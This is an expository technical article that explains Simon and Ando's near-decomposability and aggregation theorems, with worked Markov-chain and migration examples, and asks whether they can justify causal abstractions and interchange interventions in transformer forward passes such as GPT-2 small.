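# Applying weak-coupling aggregation conditions to neural network forward passes

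## Background: blocks, forward passes and high-level causal models

Weak-coupling aggregation simplifies a large system by grouping its variables into blocks that affect one another only weakly, then describing each block by one number or a few. The usual example is a building from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Its outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate poorly. Each cubicle has a thermometer, and at the start the readings vary widely.

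After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. So after the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

The equations of heat flow show where this comes from. If all cubicles are the same size, the temperature $T_i$ of cubicle $i$ changes as

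$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i),$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat passes between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of difference. That rate is zero if the two share no wall, large if only a partition separates them, and small if a room wall does. List the cubicles room by room, and all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix. Simon writes $\varepsilon$ for an upper bound on everything outside those squares.

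Each room here is a *block*. The *coupling strength*, $\varepsilon$, is the size of the largest influence that one block has on another in a single step. A system is *nearly completely decomposable* (Simon's term is "nearly decomposable") if the links between its blocks are all weak in both directions. A room's *aggregate variable* is the single temperature that stands for it. If two cubicles in a room start at 14 and 22 degrees, both reach about 18 long before the room next door has much effect, and from then on 18 is enough to describe the room.

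The proof behind the example is in Simon and Ando (1961), *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. Their result splits such a system into independent subsystems, which govern the short run, and an aggregate system with one variable per subsystem, which governs the long run. The result holds only under conditions on how weak the links are and how long one waits. Simon called near-decomposability a rather strong property that vanishingly few conceivable systems have. He believed it is common in nature, but it cannot be assumed of a neural network.

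### The forward pass of a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and its *forward pass* is the calculation that turns an input text into a prediction. The text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still like to use because experiments on it need little compute, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

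Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between token positions, and in models like GPT-2 a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ like this:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l,$$

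$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l.$$

Here $h_l$ is the collection of vectors, one per position, that enters the layer, and Norm rescales each vector. Both parts add their output to what was already there, which is why the running vector at each position has the name *residual stream*. Lump the two additions together and the layer becomes

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

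After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vectors into probabilities for the next token.

This looks a lot like the building, where the temperatures a minute from now are the current temperatures plus a small correction. But the coefficients of heat flow stay the same over time, so the cubicles even out if we wait long enough. GPT-2 small applies $f_0$ through $f_{11}$ in order, each with its own weights, and then stops. As Csordás and colleagues note, transformers lack recurrence across layers, so their depth limits how many steps of computation they can perform. A model that writes a long answer runs a new pass for every token, but each pass has the same number of layers.

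Someone has to choose the blocks in a transformer, whereas a building's walls already mark them. The blocks could be the layers, or they could be the token positions, with attention as the only channel between them. A less visible option is a *subspace* of the residual stream, meaning a set of directions in the vector that may serve one purpose while other directions serve another.

### Causal models and the abstraction map

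A *structural causal model* consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from the values of others. An *intervention* sets one or more variables to chosen values, overriding their equations, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Fixing a variable and observing what changes downstream shows what it causes.

A neural network is already a causal model in this sense. Every internal number is a variable, and the weights supply the equations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) concede in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But those facts take the form of weight matrices and long vectors, and reading them teaches a person very little about how the network does its job. Researchers therefore want a second, much smaller causal model that describes the same computation in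 terms a person can follow.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a toy task. A network receives three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third, and as a causal model that procedure is

$$S_1 = x + y, \qquad w = z, \qquad S_2 = S_1 + w.$$

The hypothesis is that the network does the same thing, with a hidden state at some location $L_1$ holding the partial sum $S_1$ and another at $L_2$ holding $w$. Correct answers alone cannot show this, because a network could also reach the right total by adding $y$ and $z$ first, or by a method no person would use.

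Comparing the two models requires an *abstraction map*, $\tau$, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes as a translation from the states of a neural network into the states of an algorithm. In the toy task, $\tau$ takes the whole vector at $L_1$ and returns one number between 0 and 18. Interpretability researchers mostly use a restricted kind of map, which sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, assigns one group to each high-level variable and discards the rest. If such a map passes the test below, the high-level model is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. In the example of rooms and cubicles, the neurons at $L_1$ correspond to the cubicles, and $S_1$ corresponds to the reading on the one remaining thermometer.

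The test is about interventions. Write $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model, $i$ for an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ for the matching intervention on the high-level model. Then the abstraction is exact if, for every $i$ that has a match,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe this kind of condition as requiring two procedures to give the same outcome. One is to intervene on the low-level model and translate the outcome, and the other is to translate the intervention and compute the outcome with the high-level model.

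Beckers and Halpern also warn against merging variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ into their sum if two settings with the same sum can lead to different outcomes. In the building, suppose one room has cubicles at 14 and 22 degrees and another has both at 18. The rooms have the same average temperature, but they are not interchangeable in the first few minutes, because a neighbour across the wall from the 22-degree cubicle receives more heat than it would from an 18-degree one. After a few hours they are almost interchangeable. Weak links combined with waiting are therefore one way to get a coarse variable that avoids this problem.

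### One interchange intervention, and then many

Causal abstraction leaves open which interventions to try. For neural networks, researchers usually choose the *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching. They run the network on one input while setting some internal part to the value it takes on another input, so the part only takes values that the network produces.

In the toy task, we run the network on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the vector at $L_1$. We then run it on the base input (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the vector at $L_1$ with the recorded one. The high-level model predicts an output of 12, because $S_1$ is set to 4 + 5 while $z$ stays at 3. If the network also outputs 12, that is evidence that $L_1$ plays the causal role of $S_1$. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, 9 would fit a location that holds only $x$, and 15 would suggest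 that $L_1$ already held the complete sum.

A single success proves little. With (2, 1, 7) as the source, for example, the partial sum is 3, the same as in the base run, so the prediction is 6 whether or not $L_1$ matters. Geiger and colleagues require agreement for every pair of inputs to establish the abstraction exactly. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, and the check must be repeated for $w$ and $L_2$.

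Real networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers report a proportion. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{L_1 \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{S_1 \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of sampled pairs, $b$ the base input, $s$ the source input, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score depends on which pairs go into $D$. A near miss also counts as a plain failure, which is one reason why other error measures exist. IIA is still in use as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, introduces it in those terms.

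A network can do its task perfectly and still score badly on IIA, as a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab stresses. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found this in a real transformer, GPT-2 small, on the addition task. They fine-tuned the model until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched each layer for a 256-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that behaved like $x$, like $x+y$, and so on. They chose the directions using distributed alignment search, an optimisation procedure that rotates the coordinates so that swaps along them match the high-level model as well as possible.

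Up through layer 4 they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11 they could locate only the complete sum. In the layers between, $x+y$ did better than $y+z$ or $x+z$, probably because the network can use $x$ but not $z$ at the position of $y$, yet even $x+y$ was right only part of the time. The complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, but that hypothesis is trivial because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation is mostly right or could be completely misleading when 70% of the interventions succeed. They assign different high-level models to different inputs, which raises the scores but doesn't explain why a given coarse description works where it does.

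### Could aggregation theory supply the reasons?

An interchange intervention tests a coarse description that someone has already proposed, including a variable such as $x+y$ and a place in the network to look for it. Aggregation theory uses the strengths of the links to derive when one number per block is a safe description and how large the error can get. This raises the question of whether the theory could give reasons, before any experiment, to expect that a causal abstraction of a network holds, or could explain why one holds only in part.

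Geiger and colleagues (2023) show that, in causal abstraction, merging variables or values does not always produce a valid high-level model. In their example, $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y$ is $X + 2$. If we merge the two values of $X$, the high-level model no longer determines whether $Y$ is 2 or 3. They note that one could characterise exactly when such a merger succeeds, but leave that to future work.

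Both fields also draw on Simon's work. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, from 1988, brought Simon and Ando's theorems into artificial intelligence as a justification for qualitative abstraction. In 1994 Yumi Iwasaki and Simon built causal models of systems away from equilibrium, and Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, argues that these models depend on near-decomposability. In one of Iwasaki and Simon's examples, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, the correct causal arrows depend on how long one waits. Adding a bucket of water increases the depth, which raises the pressure at the bottom and speeds up the outflow. Pressure and outflow adjust almost at once, while depth changes slowly, so the model can treat the fast variables as settled while the depth is still changing. Once the tub reaches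 equilibrium, outflow equals inflow, and depth no longer appears among the causes of outflow.

Causal abstraction papers cite Iwasaki and Simon for the general idea of clustering variables. Beckers and Halpern list them among those who cluster many small variables into one large one, and the 2023 paper *Causal Abstraction* traces the implicit idea of constructive abstraction back at least to them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) goes back further, citing Simon and Ando's 1961 article for the idea that abstractions often arise by ignoring low-level distinctions. These papers' definitions of constructive abstraction contain no $\varepsilon$ and do not distinguish fast from slow dynamics.

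Weak links are not necessary for a causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a fully connected network can have a high-level model with far fewer connections. In the addition network, $L_1$ may receive input from $z$, and its contents may correlate with $z$, although $S_1$ does not depend on $z$. Weak links are at best sufficient, and Simon's argument that they are sufficient relies on the example of a building whose temperatures have several hours to settle.

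## What Simon and Ando proved, and under which conditions

Simon and Ando's theorem is about systems that apply one fixed matrix to their state over and over. If $x_t$ is the list of all the variables at step $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = P\,x_t,$$

where the entry $p_{ij}$ is the amount that variable $j$ contributes to variable $i$ one step later. With no links between the blocks, every non-zero entry would lie in the squares along the diagonal. Call that matrix $P^*$. The theorem covers matrices that are close to it:

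$$P = P^* + \varepsilon C.$$

The entries of $C$ are at most 1 in size, so $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the links. Time can also be continuous, as it is for heat. Fisher and Ando (1962) note in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* that continuous time makes no essential difference, and that redefining the variables can absorb influences from more than one step back.

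The argument rests on eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of values that $P$ multiplies by a single number, leaving its proportions alone. The number is the eigenvalue, which the older papers call a characteristic root, or just a root. If the roots are all different, any starting state is a sum of such patterns, and

$$x_t = \sum_k c_k\,\lambda_k^{\,t}\,v_k,$$

where the starting state fixes the constants $c_k$. After six steps, a pattern with root 0.4 has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size, while a pattern with root 0.98 has lost only about 11%. A block's *leading root* is the one whose pattern takes longest to die out.

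The theorem requires the leading root of every block to be larger in absolute value than all the non-leading roots of every block. If this holds and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the system goes through four stages.

### The four stages

Simon and Ando illustrated the stages with a four-variable matrix. Rogers (1975), in *Shrinking Large-Scale Population Projection Models by Aggregation and Decomposition*, reads it as yearly migration between the North, South, East and West of a country:

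$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9700 & 0.0200 & 0 & 0.0002\\ 0.0295 & 0.9800 & 0 & 0.0002\\ 0.0005 & 0 & 0.9600 & 0.0396\\ 0 & 0 & 0.0400 & 0.9600\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column shows where the people of one region go. Each year, 97% of the North's population stays, 2.95% moves to the South and 0.05% moves to the East. The North and South form one block, and the East and West form the other.

In the first stage, called *short-run dynamics*, people move between the two regions in each pair, and the links between the pairs hardly matter. If those links were cut, the North and South would approach a 40:60 split, and the gap from that split would shrink by 5% a year. The East and West would approach a 50:50 split, and the gap would shrink by 8% a year.

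By year 128 the system has reached *short-run equilibrium*. Of the people who started in the North, 39.0% are in the North, 57.9% are in the South, and about 3% are in the other pair of regions. Of those who started in the South, 39.3% are in the North and 58.6% are in the South. A person's location still depends strongly on which pair they started in, but hardly at all on which region within that pair.

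During the *long-run dynamics* that follow, the two pairs exchange people over thousands of years, and each pair's total changes while its internal split stays nearly constant. Finally, in *long-run equilibrium*, the leading root of the whole matrix dominates, and the North, South, East and West end up with 20%, 30%, 25% and 25% of the population, regardless of where everyone began.

*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) proves the result for matrices of probabilities and describes the same process using powers of the matrix. In Hartfiel's layout, each row is a starting state. As the power increases, the rows within each diagonal block become identical first, and then the blocks in the same column become multiples of one another. Once the rows in a block are identical, its starting states all lead to the same future, as Beckers and Halpern require of settings that share a coarse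 value.

### Building the aggregate matrix

During the long-run dynamics, one number per block is enough to track the system. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, by Iwasaki and Inderpal Bhandari, shows how to derive the equations for those numbers in a general linear system.

First cut the links and find the leading eigenvector of each block, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. Let $v_j$ be the entry for variable $j$, and let $y_J$ be the sum of all the variables in block $J$. Once the block has settled, each variable holds a fixed share of the total, so $x_j \approx v_j\,y_J$. Put that into the original equations, add up the equations within each block, and the result is a small matrix with entries

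$$\bar p_{IJ} = \sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in J} p_{ij}\,v_j.$$

In the migration example, the North is the only region in its pair that sends people to the other pair. It sends 0.0005 of its population a year and holds 0.4 of the pair's population, so the pair loses 0.0002 of its people a year. In the other pair, only the West sends people out, at a rate of 0.0004 a year, and it holds half the population, so that pair also loses 0.0002 a year. The aggregate matrix therefore describes two variables instead of four, with 0.9998 on the diagonal and 0.0002 elsewhere.

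The variables need not be probabilities or shares of a population. Iwasaki and Bhandari work through a continuous-time model of four species that prey on one another. Patterns in this model shrink as $e^{\lambda t}$, and the leading root is the negative one closest to zero. One block has roots of −0.565 and −49.5. After 0.1 time units, the fast pattern has shrunk to 0.7% of its original size and the slow one to about 95%. From then on, the first species makes up about 32% of the block's total and the second about 68%.

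Simon and Ando also allow a block to have several slow roots. The modeller picks a threshold and gives the block one aggregate variable for each root slower than the threshold. Using one variable per block is a special case. With too many slow roots, the aggregate model is hardly smaller than the original.

### A four-state example

A smaller system lets us compare the aggregate model with the truth at every step. A marker jumps between four states, which form the blocks $A = (a_1, a_2)$ and $B = (b_1, b_2)$. From $a_1$ it stays with probability 0.68, moves to $a_2$ with probability 0.30 and crosses to $b_1$ with probability 0.02. From $a_2$ it moves to $a_1$ with probability 0.30 and otherwise stays. Block $B$ mirrors $A$:

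$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 0.30 & 0.02 & 0\\ 0.30 & 0.70 & 0 & 0\\ 0.02 & 0 & 0.68 & 0.30\\ 0 & 0 & 0.30 & 0.70\end{pmatrix}.$$

To get $P^*$, delete the two entries of 0.02 between the blocks and add 0.02 to the chance of staying in $a_1$ or $b_1$, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Each block then has roots of 1 and 0.4, and its leading eigenvector is an even split. The marker spends half its time in $a_1$, the only state of $A$ that leaks, so the aggregate model moves it from $A$ to $B$ with probability $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$ per step. After $t$ steps, its chance of being in $B$ is

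$$\tfrac12\,(1 - 0.98^{\,t}).$$

The true chance depends on where in $A$ the marker started:

| Steps | True chance of being in B, from a1 | True chance of being in B, from a2 | Aggregate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0332 | 0.0060 | 0.0198 |
| 8 | 0.0870 | 0.0586 | 0.0746 |
| 32 | 0.2415 | 0.2237 | 0.2381 |
| 128 | 0.4603 | 0.4576 | 0.4623 |

After 2 steps, the aggregate model's estimate is 40% too low for a marker that started in $a_1$ and more than three times too high for one that started in $a_2$. After 32 steps, it is 1.4% too low in the first case and 6.4% too high in the second.

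The improvement is clearer in relative terms than in absolute ones. For a marker that started in $a_2$, the gap is 0.0138 after 2 steps and 0.0144 after 32. A marker that starts in $a_1$ is more likely to leak out of the block in the first few steps, before its position within the block evens out, than one that starts in $a_2$. The effect of this difference fades only as fast as the blocks mix with each other. So the distribution within a block can even out quickly while the block's initial state still slightly affects the rest of the system.

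The example also shows two kinds of error. *Decoupling error* comes from deleting the links between blocks, and *aggregation error* comes from replacing a block's full state with its aggregate variable. With the links deleted, a marker that starts in $a_1$ has a 0.70 chance of being there one step later, close to the true 0.68. The aggregate model gives 0.495 because it assumes an even split within the block from the start. But the decoupled model keeps the marker in $A$ forever, when by step 32 there is almost a one-in-four chance that it is elsewhere. The decoupled model is therefore the better choice for the first few steps, and the aggregate model is better after that.

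Aggregation error can be zero even when the links are strong. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ both leaked with probability 0.01, and the same held for the states in $B$, the aggregate model would be exact from the first step. Dayar and Stewart's *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* gives the general condition, *lumpability*, which requires all the states in a block to have the same total probability of moving to any other given block. In the paper's first example, every state in one block moves to the other with probability 0.4, every state in the other moves back with probability 0.7, and the two-state model has no error.

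They expect only a small percentage of the Markov chains that arise in practice to be lumpable. (A Markov chain is a system, like this one, whose next state depends only on its present state.) Weak links make a chain approximately lumpable, because if no state in a block leaks more than $\varepsilon$, the leaks of any two states in it differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

### Why both conditions are needed

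The first condition is that $\varepsilon$ is small, but the theorem gives no numerical threshold. Fisher and Ando explain that "sufficiently weak" depends on how good an approximation one wants. For any standard short of exactness, some non-zero coupling is weak enough to meet it. This guarantees that a suitable $\varepsilon$ exists, but not that a particular system's $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

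Rogers split the nine census divisions of the United States into groups, ignored some of the migration levels below 8%, and projected the 1958 population forward to 2008. The full model gave 422 million people, while two split versions gave 441 million and 435 million. Rogers thought 8% was probably much too high a cutoff, but attributed most of the error to how crudely the split models compensated for the missing migration. The example is therefore only weak evidence about how much coupling is too much.

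The second condition, *time-scale separation*, requires each block to settle internally much faster than the blocks affect one another. Iwasaki and Bhandari justify it by writing the solution as two sums, one containing the leading pattern of each block and the other containing everything else. Aggregation discards the second sum, so every term in it has to die out before the first sum does.

The slowest-decaying pattern in each block must decay more slowly than the discarded patterns in every block, not just those in its own. Suppose that in continuous time one block has roots of −0.5 and −2, and another has roots of −5 and −50. After one time unit, the −2 pattern is at 13.5% of its original size and the −5 pattern is at 0.7%. An aggregate model with one variable per block would keep the −5 pattern and discard the −2 pattern, even though the −2 pattern is then twenty times as large relative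 to its original size. Here the first block needs two aggregate variables, and the second arguably needs none for the long run.

With probabilities, this problem takes a different form. Every block of $P^*$ has a leading root of exactly 1, so the leading roots always tie for slowest, and the distance from 1 to the next root matters instead. If the chance of moving between $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the four-state example drops from 0.30 to 0.01, with the same change in $B$ and the 0.02 leak unchanged, each block's roots become 1 and 0.98. The even split is still the leading eigenvector, so the aggregate model makes the same predictions as before. After 32 steps it predicts a 0.238 chance of being in $B$, but the true chance is 0.327 from $a_1$ and 0.057 from $a_2$. The 0.02 coupling worked well earlier, but it is now larger than the 0.01 links within each block.

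Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, analyzed the approximation error for matrices of probabilities. The error depends on the maximum coupling $\varepsilon$ and on the blocks' indecomposability and conditioning. Indecomposability is how strongly the parts of a block are linked to each other. A block that almost splits in two, like the ones with the 0.01 links, settles slowly and makes the error larger. Conditioning is how much a block's eigenvalues and eigenvectors move when its entries change slightly. The weak links between blocks affect each block much like a small change to its entries, so in a badly conditioned block even a small $\varepsilon$ can distort the proportions that the aggregate model relies on. Courtois also showed how to compute estimates of order $\varepsilon^2$ from the blocks' eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

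In the well-behaved version of the four-state example, the aggregate model's slow root is 0.98 and the true one is 0.9807. The difference of 0.0007 is of the same order as $\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.0004. It arises because $a_1$, the state that leaks, holds slightly less probability than $a_2$ while the blocks are still mixing. If the marker starts in $a_1$, then after 32 steps $a_1$ holds 49.4% of the probability in $A$ instead of 50%.

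Truffet's *Near Complete Decomposability* notes that the error of Courtois's aggregation method is generally of order $\varepsilon$; later methods reach higher orders. An error of order $\varepsilon$ is at most some constant times $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The constant depends on the other properties of the blocks, and if it is huge, a small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee a small error.

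*On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains* reports that the long-run distribution of such a chain is quite sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities, so small errors in measuring the links are a further difficulty. In the aggregate model, if $A$ and $B$ both leak 0.010 per step, each ends up with half of the probability. If $A$ really leaks 0.015 while $B$ still leaks 0.010, $A$'s share falls to 40%. An error of half a percentage point in one weak link changes $A$'s share by ten points, because the long-run distribution depends on the ratio of the leaks, and both are tiny.

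### One-way influence and nonlinear systems

The theorem as stated so far requires weak links in both directions. Two years after it appeared, Ando and Fisher extended it to systems where influence in one direction may be strong. They call these systems *nearly decomposable*. Simon had used that name for systems with weak links in both directions, which Ando and Fisher call *nearly completely decomposable*. With the blocks in the right order, the matrix of a nearly decomposable system has large entries in the diagonal blocks and possibly on one side of them, and only small entries on the other side.

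Rogers gives the example of people who migrate only to larger urban regions, so all the migration runs one way when the regions are ordered by size. Fisher and Ando use arms races, each a group of countries that build up weapons in response to one another. If even one country in a second race also responds strongly to the weapons stocks in a first race, but the first race barely responds to the second, the system is nearly decomposable but not nearly completely decomposable.

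The results are much the same as before. In the short run, the system behaves as if the weak feedback were missing. Fisher and Ando add that, under both theorems, the variables within a set start to move in proportion before the whole system settles, so one can study the influences between sets using one index per set. Information in a forward pass also flows only one way, from earlier layers to later ones, but the weights differ at each step, whereas this theorem too assumes that the matrix stays the same.

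Both theorems are for linear systems, and Fisher and Ando wrote in 1962 that they were strictly known to hold only when the relations among the variables are linear. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, then obtained similar results for one nonlinear class, from an economic model of how prices change when doubling every input doubles the output (constant returns to scale). These results concern the system's asymptotic behaviour, or where it heads after many steps. They show that linearity isn't strictly necessary, but they don't extend the theorems to nonlinear systems in general.

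### What counts as a cause depends on the time-scale

Simon and Ando proved which variables one can leave out at each stage. Weinberger uses Iwasaki and Simon's bathtub example to argue that this also affects which variables count as causes, and in particular which are *exogenous*, meaning that nothing else in the model determines them.

Iwasaki (1988), in *Causal Ordering*, gives equations for it. Let $Q_{in}$ and $Q_{out}$ be the rates of flow in and out, $A$ the amount of water, $P$ the pressure at the bottom and $K$ the opening of the drain. Once the water level is steady,

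$$Q_{out} = Q_{in}, \qquad Q_{out} = K P, \qquad A = c\,P,$$

where $c$ is a constant and someone outside the model sets $Q_{in}$ and $K$. Simon's method reads the causal order off the order in which we can solve the equations. The inflow gives the outflow, the outflow and the drain opening give the pressure, and the pressure gives the amount of water. So the causal order is

$$Q_{in} \rightarrow Q_{out} \rightarrow P \rightarrow A,$$

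with $K$ also acting on $P$.

This order correctly predicts what happens when someone opens the drain further, although it seems backwards next to the everyday order, which runs from water to pressure to outflow. Suppose that 10 litres a minute flow in and someone opens the drain so that $K$ doubles. The outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute, the tub starts to empty, and the pressure falls with it. When the level is steady again, the outflow is back at 10 and the tub holds half as much water. Opening the drain has changed the final pressure and amount of water but not the final outflow.

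The everyday order comes back if we stop assuming a steady level and replace the first equation with

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = Q_{in} - Q_{out}.$$

At any given moment the amount of water is now a starting point, left over from what has already flowed in and out. It fixes the pressure, and the pressure and the drain fix the outflow:

$$A \rightarrow P \rightarrow Q_{out}.$$

The amount of water came last in the first model but comes first in this one, and the outflow is now an effect of the pressure rather than a cause of it.

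In Weinberger's tub example, the amount of water quickly affects the pressure, which in turn quickly affects the outflow. He compares these links to the exchange inside a block. The difference between inflow and outflow acts on the whole tub and corresponds to the slow aggregate influence across blocks.

Iwasaki and Simon use two operations to move between such models. *Equilibrating* a variable treats it as having already settled, which gives a model for a longer time-scale. *Exogenizing* a variable treats it as unaffected by the others, or even as constant, because it responds to them too slowly to matter, which gives a model for a shorter time-scale. Weinberger illustrates exogenizing with rainfall and wheat. Over a few years, rainfall affects the harvest but the harvest has no noticeable effect on rainfall, so rainfall is exogenous. Over a century, farming influences the climate, so rainfall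 is no longer exogenous.

Not every combination of these operations is valid. Iwasaki proves that equilibrating is always safe for a variable that helps to determine its own rate of change. The amount of water, $A$, isn't such a variable, because it doesn't appear on the right-hand side of its own equation. If we treat the amount as settled while the inflow and outflow are still adjusting slowly, the two flows must be equal, but both already have values, which may well differ. Which variables can be treated as settled depends on how fast the parts of the system actually adjust.

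Weinberger considers the reply that the dependence on time-scale is a feature of the models, and that a sufficiently detailed model would not have it. But causal models are built from assumptions about which variables are exogenous and which are independent, so if those assumptions depend on the time-scale, the models do too. The reply has some force for the bathtub. Iwasaki starts from a fully dynamic model, with a rate of change for every variable, and derives the everyday order from it as an approximation, so nobody has to pick one order as the true one. But people want the smaller models for explanation, and each holds only at certain times after an intervention. For example, opening the drain raises the outflow a second later, but within an hour the outflow has returned to its previous level.

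## What could replace slow time in a fixed number of layers

A forward pass has no single matrix that acts at every step, so we need something in the network to serve as $P$ before we can check the conditions of Simon and Ando's theorem. We can either stack the activations of all the layers into one long vector or treat depth as time.

### Stacking the layers

Take a linear network with one number per layer. The first layer copies the input $u$, the second doubles the first, and the third adds the first layer's value to three times the second's. As a single system, that is

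$$x_{t+1} = M x_t + \begin{pmatrix} u\\ 0\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 2 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $u = 1$ and an initial state of all zeros, the state becomes (1, 0, 0), then (1, 2, 1), then (1, 2, 7), and stays there. The last entry, 7, is the network's output, and the same matrix acts at every step, as the theorem requires.

But $M$ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, because no layer feeds itself or an earlier layer, so all its eigenvalues are zero. The theorem requires the leading eigenvalue of each block to exceed all the non-leading eigenvalues, which is impossible when they are all zero. Grouping the activations by layer, token position or subspace doesn't help, because each activation still depends only on activations that the network computed earlier, so each block's own matrix also has only zero eigenvalues.

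The method of proof also fails for $M$. It writes any state as a sum of eigenvectors, but the only eigenvectors of $M$ are multiples of (0, 0, 1).

The roots also don't show how strong the links are. If we change the 2 and the 3 to 2,000 and 3,000, the output rises from 7 to 6,000,001, but every root is still zero. $M$ is an extreme case of a *non-normal matrix*, one whose eigenvectors are not orthogonal. Such a matrix can amplify a change for a while even when its eigenvalues imply decay, and in a forward pass the amplification may last for the whole computation.

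Ando and Fisher's theorem for one-way influence looks like a better fit, since it allows strong links from earlier blocks to later ones. But it still requires dynamics inside each block, and a block that is a single layer has none.

### Treating depth as time

The alternative is to count each layer as one tick of a clock. The rule that takes the state from one tick to the next is then the layer itself, a nonlinear map with its own weights. For small changes we can still use a matrix. The *layer Jacobian* $J_l$ says how a small change entering layer $l$ changes what leaves it, so a small change $\delta_0$ at the start becomes

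$$\delta_L \approx J_{L-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0$$

after $L$ layers. In Simon and Ando's system, every factor is $P$ and the product is $P^L$. In a network the factors differ, and each also depends on the input text, because a nonlinear layer responds differently at different points.

The eigenvalues of the separate factors reveal little about such a product. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 1\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

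Both $A$ and $B$ have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. Applying $A$ in all twelve layers of a network shrinks every change to about 1% of its original size or less, but alternating $A$ and $B$ over twelve layers can multiply a change by more than 8,000.

*Singular values* work better here. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. The largest singular value of a product is never more than the product of the factors' largest singular values. $A$ and $B$ each have a largest singular value of about 2.12, and the pair can amplify a change by a factor of 2.12 squared, or about 4.49.

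Depth does resemble time in one limit. According to *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026), a very deep residual network approaches an ordinary differential equation if its weights vary smoothly from layer to layer, and an equation driven by random noise if each layer has independent random weights. The simplest smooth case, a network with the same weights in every layer, is also the closest to Simon and Ando's. In general, the law of motion changes over time even in the smooth limit.

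A forward pass also has only a few layers in which differences inside a block can shrink. For a difference to fall to 1% of its original size over GPT-2 small's 12 layers, each layer has to remove about a third of what remains. If it has to fall that far within 4 layers, so that the aggregate description applies to the other 8, each of those 4 layers has to remove about two thirds.

### Depth scales in random networks

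Theorists have measured settling in layers before, though in untrained networks. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) studied fully connected networks with random weights and biases. They used a *mean-field* approximation, which treats the values in a wide layer as draws from a normal distribution. They followed two quantities through the layers, the average squared size $q$ of the signal from a single input and the correlation $c$ between the signals from two different inputs.

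Both approach fixed values exponentially:

$$|q_l - q^*| \sim e^{-l/\xi_q}, \qquad |c_l - c^*| \sim e^{-l/\xi_c}.$$

The *depth scales* $\xi_q$ and $\xi_c$ are the network's counterparts of relaxation times. Each is the number of layers over which the remaining gap shrinks to about 37% of its size.

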